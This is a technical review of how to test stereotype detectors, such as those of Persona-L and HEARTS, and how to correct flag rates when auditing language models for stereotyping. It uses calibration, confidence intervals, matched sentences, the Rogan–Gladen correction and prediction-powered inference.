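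Fine-tuned encoders are often overconfident, because training keeps rewarding higher scores for the correct label even after the model ranks it first. Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the raw scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the first example become 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The softmax scores change from 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 to 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10 (rounded). The order stays the same, so a single model's accuracy doesn't change. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on validation sentences.

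In an ensemble, however, temperature scaling can change the label. Suppose two models give a sentence 0.65 for neutral and 0.35 for disability, while an overconfident third gives disability 0.95. The average for disability is 0.55, so the third model overrides the other two. Scaling the third model with a temperature of 3 lowers its 0.95 to 0.73 and the average to 0.48, which changes the label to neutral.

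Calibrating each model first is therefore useful, but the developer should still check whether the average is calibrated. If three well-calibrated models each assign a label a probability of 0.8 based on different evidence, the label is more than 80% likely to be right, yet the average is still 0.8. That average may be about right if the models have all learned the same thing. The developer can correct the average in the same way, by taking the logarithms of the averaged scores, dividing them by a new temperature and applying softmax again.

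The validation sentences must also resemble the text that the detector will check. About half of Persona-L's test sentences are stereotypes, a much higher share than one would hope to find in a persona. A temperature fitted to such data would probably leave the scores too high in use. It would also depend mostly on the common labels and could hide overconfidence about the rare Down syndrome label. Persona-L's paper reports no calibration. Until someone has checked the scores on labelled personas, it would be more honest to report that "two of three models flagged this sentence" than to give a percentage.

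### Results from other competitions

Teams in GSI:detect, the Italian gender stereotype task, compared ensembles with their own single models. In *Festa at GSI:detect*, Festa (2026) fine-tuned an Italian encoder five times, leaving out a different fifth of the 200 development texts each time. He also tried eight prompts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, four with examples and four without. The table shows the micro-F1, here the share of correct answers, for identifying the kind of stereotype.

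| Members of the ensemble | Best member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Five fine-tuned encoders, weighted | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Four prompts without examples | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| Four prompts with examples | 67.1% | 66.6% |

The scores are consistent with a total of 568 texts, so the encoder ensemble classified 24 more texts correctly than its best member, while the two prompt ensembles classified two and three fewer than theirs. Encoders trained on so few texts vary a lot, and combining them cancels out some of that variation. A single model probably makes most of the same mistakes with all four prompts.

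Comparing each prompt ensemble with its best member also understates the ensemble's value a little. Both ensembles beat the other three prompts in their group, and a developer doesn't know in advance which prompt will perform best. An ensemble can be a reasonable way to avoid picking a bad prompt.

How the classifiers were combined also mattered. When Festa combined the five encoders by plain majority vote instead of summing their weighted scores, the result fell from 52.1% to 48.9%. If the encoders were about equally good, the weights can't explain much of this difference, so the gain probably came from using the scores rather than only the votes.

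The main task was to predict the share of annotators who saw a stereotype. Always giving the average answer would score 0.5, and a perfect system would score 1. The four-model panels of Greco and colleagues had done well only on the development texts. Without examples, they scored 0.570 and 0.565, behind all three of the team's single models. Sorokoletova, Musumeci and Nardi (2026), in *DIAG-Sapienza at GSI:detect*, came first with 0.700, using a single GPT-5 prompt that asked for a score, a category and a one-sentence explanation in the same answer.

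EXIST, a yearly competition on detecting sexism in social media, had a similar outcome in 2025. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) ranks 158 runs that classified English and Spanish tweets as sexist or not.

| Rank | System | F1, sexist tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One Llama 3.1 8B model | 81.7% |
| 4 | Encoders, with uncertain tweets sent to larger models | 79.9% |
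| 10 | Majority vote of encoders | 78.4% |
| 93 | Weighted mixture of nine encoders | 75.0% |

*Mario at EXIST 2025* (2025) describes the winner, a single language model with a separate small set of trained weights for each subtask. A year earlier, an ensemble built on Mistral-7B came first in English, according to *SafeSpeech* (2025), which some of the ensemble's developers wrote. But the ensemble's F1 was 76%, the same as that of the third-placed system. Such rankings can't isolate the effect of combining models, because the teams also used different models and training methods, but they do show that a large ensemble doesn't guarantee a good result.

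### When an ensemble is worth its cost

An ensemble of three encoders needs about three times as much computation as a single encoder, which matters mainly when filtering large amounts of text. The extra computation is most worthwhile when single models are unstable or when the developer can make the models' errors differ.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of gender bias in Chinese text, fine-tunes six models on differently restructured versions of the training data to make the models differ. *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect* (2026), on classifying psychological defence mechanisms, reports that independent errors matter more than a stronger single model. Its first step, a vote among five copies of one model trained on different parts of the data, raised F1 from 31.5% to 37.3%. Persona-L's three encoders differ in design but were all trained on the same sentences. Replacing one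 with a model trained on StereoDetect, which has many neutral sentences about groups, would probably add more variety than another encoder trained on the same data.

The fourth-placed EXIST system limited its use of large prompted models by keeping its encoders' confident predictions and sending only the uncertain tweets to the larger models. This works only if the confidence scores are informative, because a confident mistake never reaches the larger models.

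Disagreement between models can also help to choose sentences for human review, but it misses shared errors. Suppose Persona-L's models all gave the same wrong answer on 250 test sentences, which is compatible with the published accuracies under a plain majority vote. They would then disagree on about 237 sentences, or 13% of the test set. A person who checked all of these would find 72 of the ensemble's 322 errors and miss the 250 shared ones. The disputed sentences would still be a good place to start, because they would contain errors about twice as often as the others (30% against 16%).

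For a persona tool, it might be more useful to pair ELECTRA with a language model prompted with a written definition of a stereotype. The prompted model hasn't been trained on Persona-L's labels, so when the two models' outputs differ, the label may be wrong.

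## Testing the detector before using it

Persona-L's detector labels 82% of its test sentences correctly, but Wu and colleagues, who built it, report that some of its flags in the finished system make no sense. Developers can catch many such faults before release. The easiest tests need only the existing test set, so it makes sense to run those first and to write or collect new sentences only for a detector that passes.

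### Scores for each label

The team published these results for the ensemble:

| Label | Test sentences | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 896 | F1 82% |
| Profession stereotype | 647 | F1 80% |
| Gender stereotype | 218 | Recall 76% |
| Down syndrome stereotype | 34 | F1 99% |

There is no precision or F1 for gender, but both can be estimated from the other figures. The overall F1 of 82.16% is evidently an average weighted by class size, because the overall recall is identical to the accuracy. That average requires an F1 for gender between 83% and 87%, which, with a recall of 76%, means a precision of at least 90%. On the test set, then, nearly all of the detector's gender flags are right, but it misses about one gender stereotype in four. A designer should therefore take gender flags seriously but not assume that unflagged text is free of gender stereotypes.

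The macro-F1, or plain average of the four F1 scores, would be 86% or 87%. Without the Down syndrome label it would be 82% or 83%, so a label with only 34 sentences raises the average by about four points. A rare label with a low score could lower it just as easily.

The HEARTS classifier's scores also vary widely, from a macro-F1 of 65.4% for gender to 96.5% for LGBTQ+ texts, and King and colleagues warn users to keep the differences in mind. In both systems, the highest score needs checking first, because it belongs to a group whose sentences came largely from a language model. GPT-4 wrote about 500 of the 530 Down syndrome sentences and two thirds of the LGBTQ+ texts, while crowdworkers wrote most of the gender and profession sentences.

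### What 34 test sentences can show

F1 can also be written in terms of hits, misses and false flags:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false flags)

With 34 true cases, an F1 that rounds to 99% means the detector made exactly one mistake. One missed case gives 66/67, or 98.5%, and one false flag gives 68/69, or 98.6%. Two mistakes would give 97% at most.

A perfect result on a small sample is compatible with an imperfect detector. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit an observed share, still works when the share is close to 100%. If all n answers are right, the lower end of the 95% interval is

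n / (n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. If Persona-L's detector caught all 34 stereotypes, its true recall could still be as low as 90%. If it missed one, the lower end drops to 85%. A developer who wanted to show a recall above 95% would need 73 correct answers without a mistake, and 381 for a recall above 99%.

Even these limits are too optimistic, because the formula assumes the sentences are independent. GPT-4 produced most of the 34 sentences by rewording the team's seeds, and only about 13 of the 30 seeds were stereotypes. If the detector consistently recognises or misses a belief however it is worded, the effective sample size is closer to 13, and the lower limit is 77%.

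The number of neutral sentences about Down syndrome matters more for false flags, and Wu and colleagues don't report it. The test set is a tenth of the data, so the 34 stereotypes in it probably represent about 340 of the 530 sentences the team added. That leaves about 190 neutral sentences, with about 19 in the test set. Even if the detector flagged none of those 19, it could still flag one in six neutral sentences about people with Down syndrome in wider use.

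### A baseline that only counts words

A simple classifier can show how hard a dataset is. King and colleagues used logistic regression on word counts, scaled so that rare words have more influence. This method gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text. It ignores word order, so "men fear women" and "women fear men" get the same score.

The table compares this baseline with ALBERT-v2, the encoder chosen for HEARTS. Both models were trained and tested on the same part of the data.

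| Part of the data | Word counts | ALBERT-v2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSD | 65.7% | 79.7% | 14.0 points |
| Nationality texts from SeeGULL | 82.0% | 88.4% | 6.4 points |
| LGBTQ+ texts from WinoQueer | 95.6% | 97.3% | 1.7 points |

The encoder clearly uses more than individual words on MGSD. But single words are nearly enough to predict the label on the LGBTQ+ texts, so ALBERT-v2's score of 97% there is weak evidence that it has learned anything about stereotypes.

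The baseline can't have got this score from the group's name, because GPT-4 kept the name in all three versions of each sentence. It more likely learned the other words, such as "abnormal" in the stereotypes, "unique" in the neutral versions and "teacups" in the nonsense. Relying on these words is partly legitimate, since the attribute is part of what makes a sentence a stereotype. But a detector that had learned only a list of insults would miss stereotypes that contain no insult, such as "People with Down syndrome are always cheerful".

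Wu and colleagues don't report a word-count baseline for Persona-L, but one of their results suggests that such a baseline would do well on Down syndrome. DistilBERT, the weakest of their four encoders, did well on this label even though it did poorly on gender and profession, so the task is probably easy.

An even simpler baseline would flag every sentence that contains the words "Down syndrome" and no others. Its score depends on how many of the 19 or so neutral sentences name the condition. If all of them do, the rule has a precision of 64% and an F1 of 78%, and the detector's 99% shows that it has learned more than to spot the phrase. If none of them do, the rule could score 100%. The published examples hint that the neutral sentences may not name it. The ones about Jason's siblings and about a woman who "loves making others laugh" read more like the team's additions about family life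 than like StereoSet items, and neither names the condition. Two examples of uncertain origin aren't enough to settle the question, but anyone with the dataset could check in a few minutes.

### Matched sentences

Wu and colleagues don't say how often the finished system flags neutral sentences as Down syndrome stereotypes, or why. The most likely explanation is a shortcut, in which the name of the condition is enough to trigger a flag. But the name may not be the only trigger, because Persona-L's chat replies are in the first person and many of their sentences probably don't mention the condition. Words about special classes, support workers or help from parents could also trigger flags, because few of the other training sentences deal with these subjects.

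Other explanations don't involve a shortcut. Half of the training sentences are probably stereotypes, so the detector may flag too readily when its confidence is low. Persona text also differs in style from crowdworkers' sentences, and the detector has to assign one of its four labels to every sentence, however unlike its training data.

Matched sentences can help to separate these causes. A developer starts with a stereotype and changes one thing at a time:

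| Sentence | What changed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| People with Down syndrome are always cheerful. | Nothing | Flag |
| People with Down syndrome usually have 47 chromosomes. | The claim | No flag |
| Anna has Down syndrome and takes the bus to the bakery. | The claim, now about one person | No flag |
| Anna's support worker helps her to plan her bus journey. | Only the subject matter remains | No flag |
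| People with asthma are always cheerful. | The group | No Down syndrome flag |

A detector that flags the first three sentences but not the fourth is probably reacting to the name. If it also flags the fourth, the subject matter alone is enough to trigger it. If it flags the asthma sentence as a Down syndrome stereotype, it has learned to respond to the phrase "always cheerful" regardless of the group mentioned. Whether it should flag that sentence in some other way depends on its labels, since hardly anyone believes the generalisation.

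Developers should count a pair as passed only if the detector classifies both sentences correctly. In pairs that keep the group and change the claim, a detector that flags every mention of Down syndrome would classify half of the sentences correctly but pass no pairs.

A hundred pairs would be a reasonable start, since a perfect result would put the lower end of the confidence interval at 96%. The pairs should cover as many different beliefs as possible. People should write them, because GPT-4 might repeat the phrasing patterns it left in the training data. The neutral sentences should be as short and blunt as the stereotypes, or the detector could tell them apart by style.

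Researchers could use the counterfactuals that King and colleagues removed from WinoQueer, such as "Heterosexual people are mean", to test whether a classifier has learned to flag every mention of a marginalised group.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya published seven sentences that work a little like matched tests. They ran the sentences through two existing detectors, one trained on MGSD and the other on EMGSD. Both detectors flagged "Not all Muslims are violent" as a stereotype, although it denies one. Both also flagged "People are completely extremist", which names no social group, but neither flagged "People are completely kind". The detectors seem to react to words such as "violent" and "extremist" regardless of the rest of the sentence. The researchers' own detector got six of the seven right, but they chose the sentences themselves, and seven is far too few to estimate an error rate.

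Listing influential words is a weaker test than comparing matched sentences. Kazi (2024), in *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions made from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, then listed the words most associated with it choosing the stereotype. For disability, the list includes "paraplegic", "downs" and "syndrom". Kazi concludes from such lists that models rely too heavily on keywords. That may well be true, but questions about disability naturally contain words for disabilities, so the list doesn't show that these words caused the choice. Changing one of the words and asking the question again would show whether that word affected the answer.

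### Data from another source

A detector that passes the matched tests may still depend on the style of one dataset, so the next step is to test it on sentences that another team collected. Shejole and Bhattacharyya did this with the MGSD and EMGSD detectors on the 1,850 test sentences of StereoDetect:

| Training data | Labels compared | Macro-F1 | F1, stereotype label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSD | 3 | 44.4% | 43.3% |
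| EMGSD | 2 | 62.9% | 49.5% |
| StereoDetect | 5 | 94.6% | 90.4% |

The macro-F1 scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers had to merge StereoDetect's five labels to fit the older detectors. The MGSD detector was scored on three labels and the EMGSD detector on two, and fewer labels make the task easier. In the last column, which is a fairer comparison, the two older detectors are only six points apart and both are far behind the new one. Flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 34% for the stereotype label.

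The EMGSD detector's two scores also show what mistakes it made. Since 376 of the 1,850 sentences were stereotypes, only one combination of hits and false flags fits both scores. The detector caught about 293 stereotypes (78%) and wrongly flagged about 514 of the other 1,474 sentences (35%), so nearly two-thirds of its flags were wrong.

This comparison favours the winning detector, because the same people wrote the definition, labelled the test sentences and trained the detector on sentences of the same kind. Shejole and Bhattacharyya acknowledge this advantage but argue that the gap in scores is too wide for it to matter. Their argument is insufficient because a difference in definitions can also produce a wide gap. StereoDetect has a separate "bias" label for judgements about individuals, such as "The psychologist sits in a big chair and he does not show any emotion". EMGSD counts many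 such sentences as stereotypes, so a detector that had learned EMGSD's labels perfectly would lose points on StereoDetect's test for flagging them.

This effect has a limit, though. StereoDetect's test set contains 372 bias sentences. Even if the EMGSD detector flagged all of them, and did so only because the two definitions differ, it would still have wrongly flagged about 142 of the remaining 1,102 sentences, or 13%. These remaining sentences are neutral or anti-stereotypes, which should also go unflagged under EMGSD's own labels. The detector also had an advantage, because StereoDetect's stereotypes come largely from StereoSet, and it had probably seen earlier versions of many of them in training.

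The objection therefore explains part of the gap, possibly a large part, but the EMGSD detector still flags too much. Some of its errors would be errors under any definition of a stereotype. For example, it flagged "Humans eat food", as did the MGSD detector. StereoDetect's test set has 359 neutral sentences that mention no social group, and publishing the results for those alone would show how common such errors are without disputes over labels.

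Labels from a third team are better still. Görge and colleagues, who measured the HEARTS classifier's drop of almost 36 points on real text, had a competing method to promote, but they made the comparison carefully. They excluded StereoSet's anti-stereotypes because these don't resemble ordinary stereotype-free sentences, and they removed items with known faults. Annotators rated the real text on three levels, from not stereotyping at all to very stereotyping. Shejole and Bhattacharyya report no test of their detector on another team's labels, so its 94.6% score may also drop on such a test.

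A developer with only one dataset can still learn something by training on one part and testing on another. King and colleagues did this with ALBERT-v2:

| Trained on | Tested on MGSD | Tested on LGBTQ+ texts | Tested on nationality texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSD | 79.7% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| LGBTQ+ texts | 60.0% | 97.3% | 70.7% |
| Nationality texts | 63.1% | 66.8% | 88.4% |
| All three | 80.2% | 97.4% | 87.3% |

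Training on the large and varied MGSD transfers better than training on either of the small synthetic parts. The classifier that reached 97.3% on LGBTQ+ texts fell to 60.0% on MGSD, and the word-count baseline fell from 95.6% to 49.8%. A classifier that never flagged anything would score about 40%. The bottom row shows only that training on all three parts works for groups in those parts. For a group in none of them, the scores in the first row are a better guide, though they are probably still too high because all three parts share StereoSet's format of stereotype, neutral version and nonsense.

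Kazi's cross-tests include disability, but they use a different task, in which the model has to pick the stereotype from two or three options. GPT-3.5 picked correctly for 73% of the disability pairs in CrowS-Pairs before any fine-tuning, and for 75% after fine-tuning on StereoSet, which has no disability category. When Kazi fine-tuned it on paraphrased StereoSet questions instead, it scored 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

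In the other direction, training on CrowS-Pairs raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on StereoSet's race questions from 82% to 89% but lowered it on the gender questions from 61% to 58%. These are small experiments with an old model. Kazi trained on only 20 StereoSet questions or 8 CrowS-Pairs questions per category and excluded the questions that the model didn't answer. Picking a stereotype from a list is also easier than flagging one, because one of the options must be right. Still, the results give no reason to expect a detector trained on gender, jobs, race and religion to handle disability without training examples about disability.

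### Longer sentences

King and colleagues plotted the HEARTS classifier's F1 scores against text length and found that the scores for longer texts tended to be lower and were more scattered.

Length may not be the cause. The plot includes every length with at least ten texts, and an F1 based on ten texts varies a lot by chance, which could explain some of the scatter. The short texts also include many easy ones, such as "LGBTQ people are unique", while many of the longer ones are StereoSet items that join two sentences. The classifier may do worse on the longer texts because their content is harder.

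A developer can test whether length affects the detector by adding harmless words to sentences that it already labels correctly. "People with Down syndrome are always cheerful" could become "During the morning break at the bakery, the manager told a new colleague that people with Down syndrome are always cheerful". The detector should still flag the longer sentence, because it contains the same stereotype. Neutral sentences need to be lengthened too, because each added word could trigger a false flag. This test is particularly relevant to Persona-L, because the caregivers and specialists whom Wu and colleagues interviewed complained that the personas' replies were too long and their language too sophisticated.

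### A trial on real output

The last test before release uses the kind of text the detector will check. For Persona-L, a developer would generate personas with different ages, jobs and themes, and chat with some of them. At least three people who know the group, ideally including people with Down syndrome, would then label every flagged sentence and a random sample of the unflagged ones, without seeing which were flagged. The unflagged sentences are needed to estimate recall.

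The participants in the Persona-L interviews also looked for stereotypes before they saw any flags. Wu and colleagues report that, compared with the participants' judgments, the detector missed some stereotypes and was sometimes oversensitive, but they give no numbers for either problem.

Small error rates add up over a whole persona. Suppose a persona has 20 sentences, none of which contains a stereotype. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of neutral sentences and its errors are independent, 64% of such personas will have at least one false flag. At a 1% error rate, 18% will. A developer should decide before the trial how many false flags designers will tolerate, because it is tempting to accept any result after seeing it.

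Neither Persona-L nor HEARTS provides everything a user needs to judge its detector. The checklist below covers the tests and a few basic facts about the data.

| A detector's report should state | Persona-L | HEARTS |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a stereotype, and in which society and period | Definition only | Definition only |
| Precision, recall and number of test sentences for each label | In part, with totals that don't match | Only macro-F1 for each group |
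| Confidence intervals, especially for rare labels | No | No |
| Whether near-copies of a sentence can be in both training and test data | No | No |
| The score of a word-count baseline | No | Yes |
| The false flag rate for neutral sentences that name each group | No | No |
| The share of matched pairs passed | No | No |
| Scores on data from another source | No | Only between parts of its own data |
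| Scores by text length | No | Yes |
| Errors on the text the detector is meant to check | Mentioned without a count | No |

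## Estimating how often a language model stereotypes

Running a detector over a language model's output gives a flag rate, the share of sentences that the detector labels as stereotypes. An auditor wants the share that really are stereotypes. Published detectors make enough errors that the two figures can be far apart, and collecting more output doesn't bring them closer.

### The HEARTS audit

To audit 16 language models, King and colleagues took 35 stereotypes from the EMGSD test set. Five each were about gender, profession, race, religion and LGBTQ+ people, and ten were about nationality. They cut each stereotype short to leave an opening, such as "My stepfather is" or "Muslims follow", and checked that their ALBERT-v2 classifier labelled every opening neutral. The models then completed each opening 30 times, in sentences of up to ten words.

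The classifier flagged about 35% of sentences from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lowest rate of the 16 models, and about 58% from LLaMA-3-70B, the highest. Newer versions within a family mostly had lower rates. Claude models had the lowest rates overall, followed by GPT, Gemini and LLaMA. The models all date from 2023 to 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. Eleven of the 35 openings have a whole group as their subject, and few users ask for such sentences, which a model can hardly complete without generalising about the group (for example, "Lesbians are").

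The 1,050 outputs per model give a less precise estimate than 1,050 independent outputs would, because 30 completions of one opening tend to resemble each other. If the outputs were independent, the 95% margin of error for a rate of 35% would be 3 percentage points either way. If all 30 completions of each opening got the same label, the audit would in effect have 35 observations per model, and the margin would be 16 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between. Comparisons between models are less affected, since every model completed the same openings, but 1,050 different openings would have been a better use of the same computing time.

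King and colleagues publish one completion per model for the opening "The laotian immigrant came to the u.s. on a", along with the classifier's verdicts:

| Completion | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| a boat | Claude 2 | Yes |
| a refugee visa | Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes |
| a visa | LLaMA-3, LLaMA-3.1, LLaMA-4 | Yes |
| for a better life | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes |
| a journey to seek new opportunities | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes |
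| a student visa | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral Medium | No |
| a scholarship | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Mistral Large 2 | No |

Arriving "on a visa" is hardly a stereotype about Laotians, so those three flags look like errors. All three are for models in the LLaMA family, which has the highest stereotype rates in the audit. If a LLaMA model gave this answer in all 30 runs, its stereotype rate would rise by almost 3 points. One opening is too little to estimate how common such errors are, but it shows that a detector's errors can depend on how a model tends to phrase its answers.

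### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 that also works for stereotype detectors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

Flags have two sources. The detector catches some of the real stereotypes, and it wrongly flags some of the other sentences:

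flag rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the true rate gives

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (recall + specificity − 1)

and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

King and colleagues don't report recall or specificity, so correcting their audit requires assuming values for both. The table below uses three pairs of values. The first two use the classifier's macro-F1, 81.5% overall and 65.4% for gender, as if it were both recall and specificity. The third uses the error rates implied by Shejole and Bhattacharyya's test of a detector trained on EMGSD.

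| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (35% flagged) | LLaMA-3-70B (58% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.5% | 81.5% | 26% | 63% |
| 65.4% | 65.4% | 1% | 76% |
| 78% | 65% | 0% | 54% |

These illustrations show that the published flag rates are consistent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet stereotyping in either a quarter of its sentences or almost none. They are not estimates of how often the two models stereotyped.

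In the first two rows, the correction lowers the smaller rate and raises the larger one. Lee and colleagues explain that the flag rate is too high when stereotypes are rare, because there are many harmless sentences to flag by mistake, and too low when they are common, because misses then outnumber false flags. If recall and specificity are equal, the flag rate goes from too high to too low at a true rate of 50%. The true rate in personas should be far below that. If 5% of their sentences were stereotypes, a detector with a recall and specificity of 81.5% would flag 22% of them.

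Even a much better classifier's raw rate needs correcting when what it detects is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model's recall was 87.1% and its specificity was 96.8%. Correcting for these errors leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

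The correction is unreliable when its inputs are poor. The denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags stereotypes and harmless sentences equally often. As it approaches 0, small errors in the other figures become large errors in the result. The numerator can also be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) based one estimate of specificity on three labelled items, and three of the four rates corrected with it were below zero. Nor can the correction recover a rate when the detector flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

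*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. An auditor who counts personas with at least one flag needs the detector's recall and specificity for whole personas. Its figures for single sentences don't apply, because each extra sentence in a persona is another chance of a false flag.

### Errors that differ between models

If the detector has the same recall and specificity for every audited model, the correction widens the gaps between models but can't change their order. LLaMA-3-70B's 23-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes 37 points in the first row of the table and 75 in the second.

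The "on a visa" flags are a reason to doubt that assumption. Suppose both models really stereotyped in 26% of their sentences and the detector's recall was 81.5% for both. To flag 35% of Claude's sentences and 58% of LLaMA's, the detector would need a specificity of 81.5% for Claude and 50% for LLaMA. Recall + specificity − 1 would then be 0.63 for Claude and 0.32 for LLaMA.

Fiedler (2026) measured similarly large gaps in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology questions, the same quantity differed between the two graded models by 0.29 with one judge and 0.35 with the other.

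Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate on biology than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Detecting stereotypes is a different task from judging biology answers, and the real differences in specificity may be smaller. But King and colleagues don't report error rates for each audited model, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between Claude and LLaMA comes from the classifier.

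Fiedler recommends reporting recall, specificity and their sum minus 1, with confidence intervals, separately for each model in a comparison. This requires people to label some of each model's output.

### Combining people and detectors

Once people are labelling output from every model, an auditor might not need the detector. With a fixed number of human labels, the auditor can either estimate the detector's error rates and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction, or count the stereotypes in a random sample. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, if recall and specificity are equal, counting is always more precise when both are below about 85%, even if the detector is run on an unlimited amount of text. When both are 90%, the correction is more precise only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between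 pairs of answers, was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than counting.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels in a different way. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the predictions for a large unlabelled sample, then subtract the average error that people find in a small labelled one. For a stereotype rate:

estimate = flag rate in the large sample − (flag rate in the labelled sample − human rate in the labelled sample)

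Suppose a detector flags 22% of 10,000 sentences from a persona tool. People label another 400 sentences, drawn at random from the tool's output, and find 28 stereotypes, or 7%. The detector flags 90 of the 400, or 22.5%, including 22 of the 28 stereotypes. It therefore overstates the rate in the labelled sample by 15.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 22% gives a corrected estimate of 6.5% for the 10,000 sentences.

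This method requires no assumption about why the detector errs. If the detector flags every mention of Down syndrome, the extra flags raise the rate in both samples and cancel out in the subtraction. But the subtraction also adds noise, and with a weak detector the result can be less precise than the human count.

A newer version limits this problem by giving the detector a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which compares automatic metrics by how much human labelling they save, uses this form. Rearranged, it is

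estimate = human rate + λ × (flag rate in the large sample − flag rate in the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 gives the human count alone. The best λ depends on how closely the detector's flags match the human labels. In the example, it is about 0.22.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 22% | ±0.8 points, around the wrong value |
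| Rogan–Gladen correction | 6.2% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 6.5% | ±4.0 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 7.0% | ±2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.22 | 6.9% | ±2.3 points |

The detector barely helps here. With the best λ, the 400 labels give an estimate about as precise as 460 labels would without a detector. With a detector that caught 25 of the 28 stereotypes and wrongly flagged only 7 sentences, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 1,140 labels alone. When stereotypes are rare, most of that gain comes from better specificity.

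The labelled sentences must be a random sample of the output under audit. In a balanced test set, where people flag 50% of the sentences as stereotypes, this detector flags 48%. An auditor who reused that set with the original formula would raise the estimate from 22% to about 24%, when the true rate is near 7%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem if the detector's recall and specificity are the same in the labelled set and the audited output. It is therefore the better choice when an auditor has an old labelled set and good reason to think that the detector's error rates carry over. Some auditors have found that these rates differ between language models, so fresh labels for each model are safer when comparing them.

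Both methods assume the human labels are correct. In *Decoding Biases* (Kumar, Sahay and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers rated the gender bias in language models' answers, and their agreement on the various questions was barely above chance (kappa between 0.01 and 0.20). A correction based on such labels would give a precise-looking rate for something the raters didn't agree on. Calculating the rate separately from each annotator's labels would show how much it depends on the annotator.

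### Persona-L against GPT-4o

To test whether retrieval reduces stereotyping, Wu and colleagues averaged the detector's scores instead of counting flags. Their system, Persona-L, looks up relevant passages in a collection of real-world accounts before it answers, and they compared its answers with those of GPT-4o without that collection.

The team defined 108 personas with Down syndrome by combining three ages, twelve occupations and three themes. Persona-L and GPT-4o answered the same questions as each persona, which produced 864 pairs of answers, or eight per persona. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean score was 33.64 for Persona-L and 34.92 for GPT-4o. A paired t-test, which uses the difference in scores within each pair, gave t = 4.65 and a p-value far below 0.001. The team concluded that retrieval can reduce stereotyping, but expects the effect to depend on the quality of the documents.

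The difference is real by that test, but it is tiny. The published variances and correlation imply that the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of about 8.1 points. The mean difference of 1.28 points is about 0.16 of that, and less than a tenth of the spread between one answer and another. With 864 pairs, even a difference this small is statistically significant:

t = 1.28 / (8.07 / √864) ≈ 4.7

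The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Each persona gave eight answers, and all personas with the same theme answered the same questions. If each theme has eight questions, there are only 24 in total, each answered by 36 personas. If retrieval helps with some questions and not others, the 36 differences for a question would be correlated. A correlation of about 0.12 would make the result non-significant at the 5% level. The team could check this by averaging the differences for each question and testing those averages.

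A bigger problem is the score itself. If a sentence's top label is a stereotype, the sentence gets that label's softmax score. If it is neutral, the sentence gets 1 minus the neutral score. The answer's score is the average over its sentences. The table shows two invented sentences with a Down syndrome score of zero:

| Neutral | Gender | Profession | Top label | Persona-L's score | 1 − neutral score |
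|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Neutral | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Gender | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The detector flags only the second sentence, yet that sentence gets the lower score. The rule adds up the evidence for all stereotypes when a sentence is neutral but counts only the strongest one when it isn't. With four labels, an unflagged sentence can score almost 0.75 and a flagged one barely more than 0.25. Using 1 minus the neutral score for every sentence fixes this. Only sentences with evidence for more than one stereotype change, so the effect on the averages may be small, but the difference the team measured is also small.

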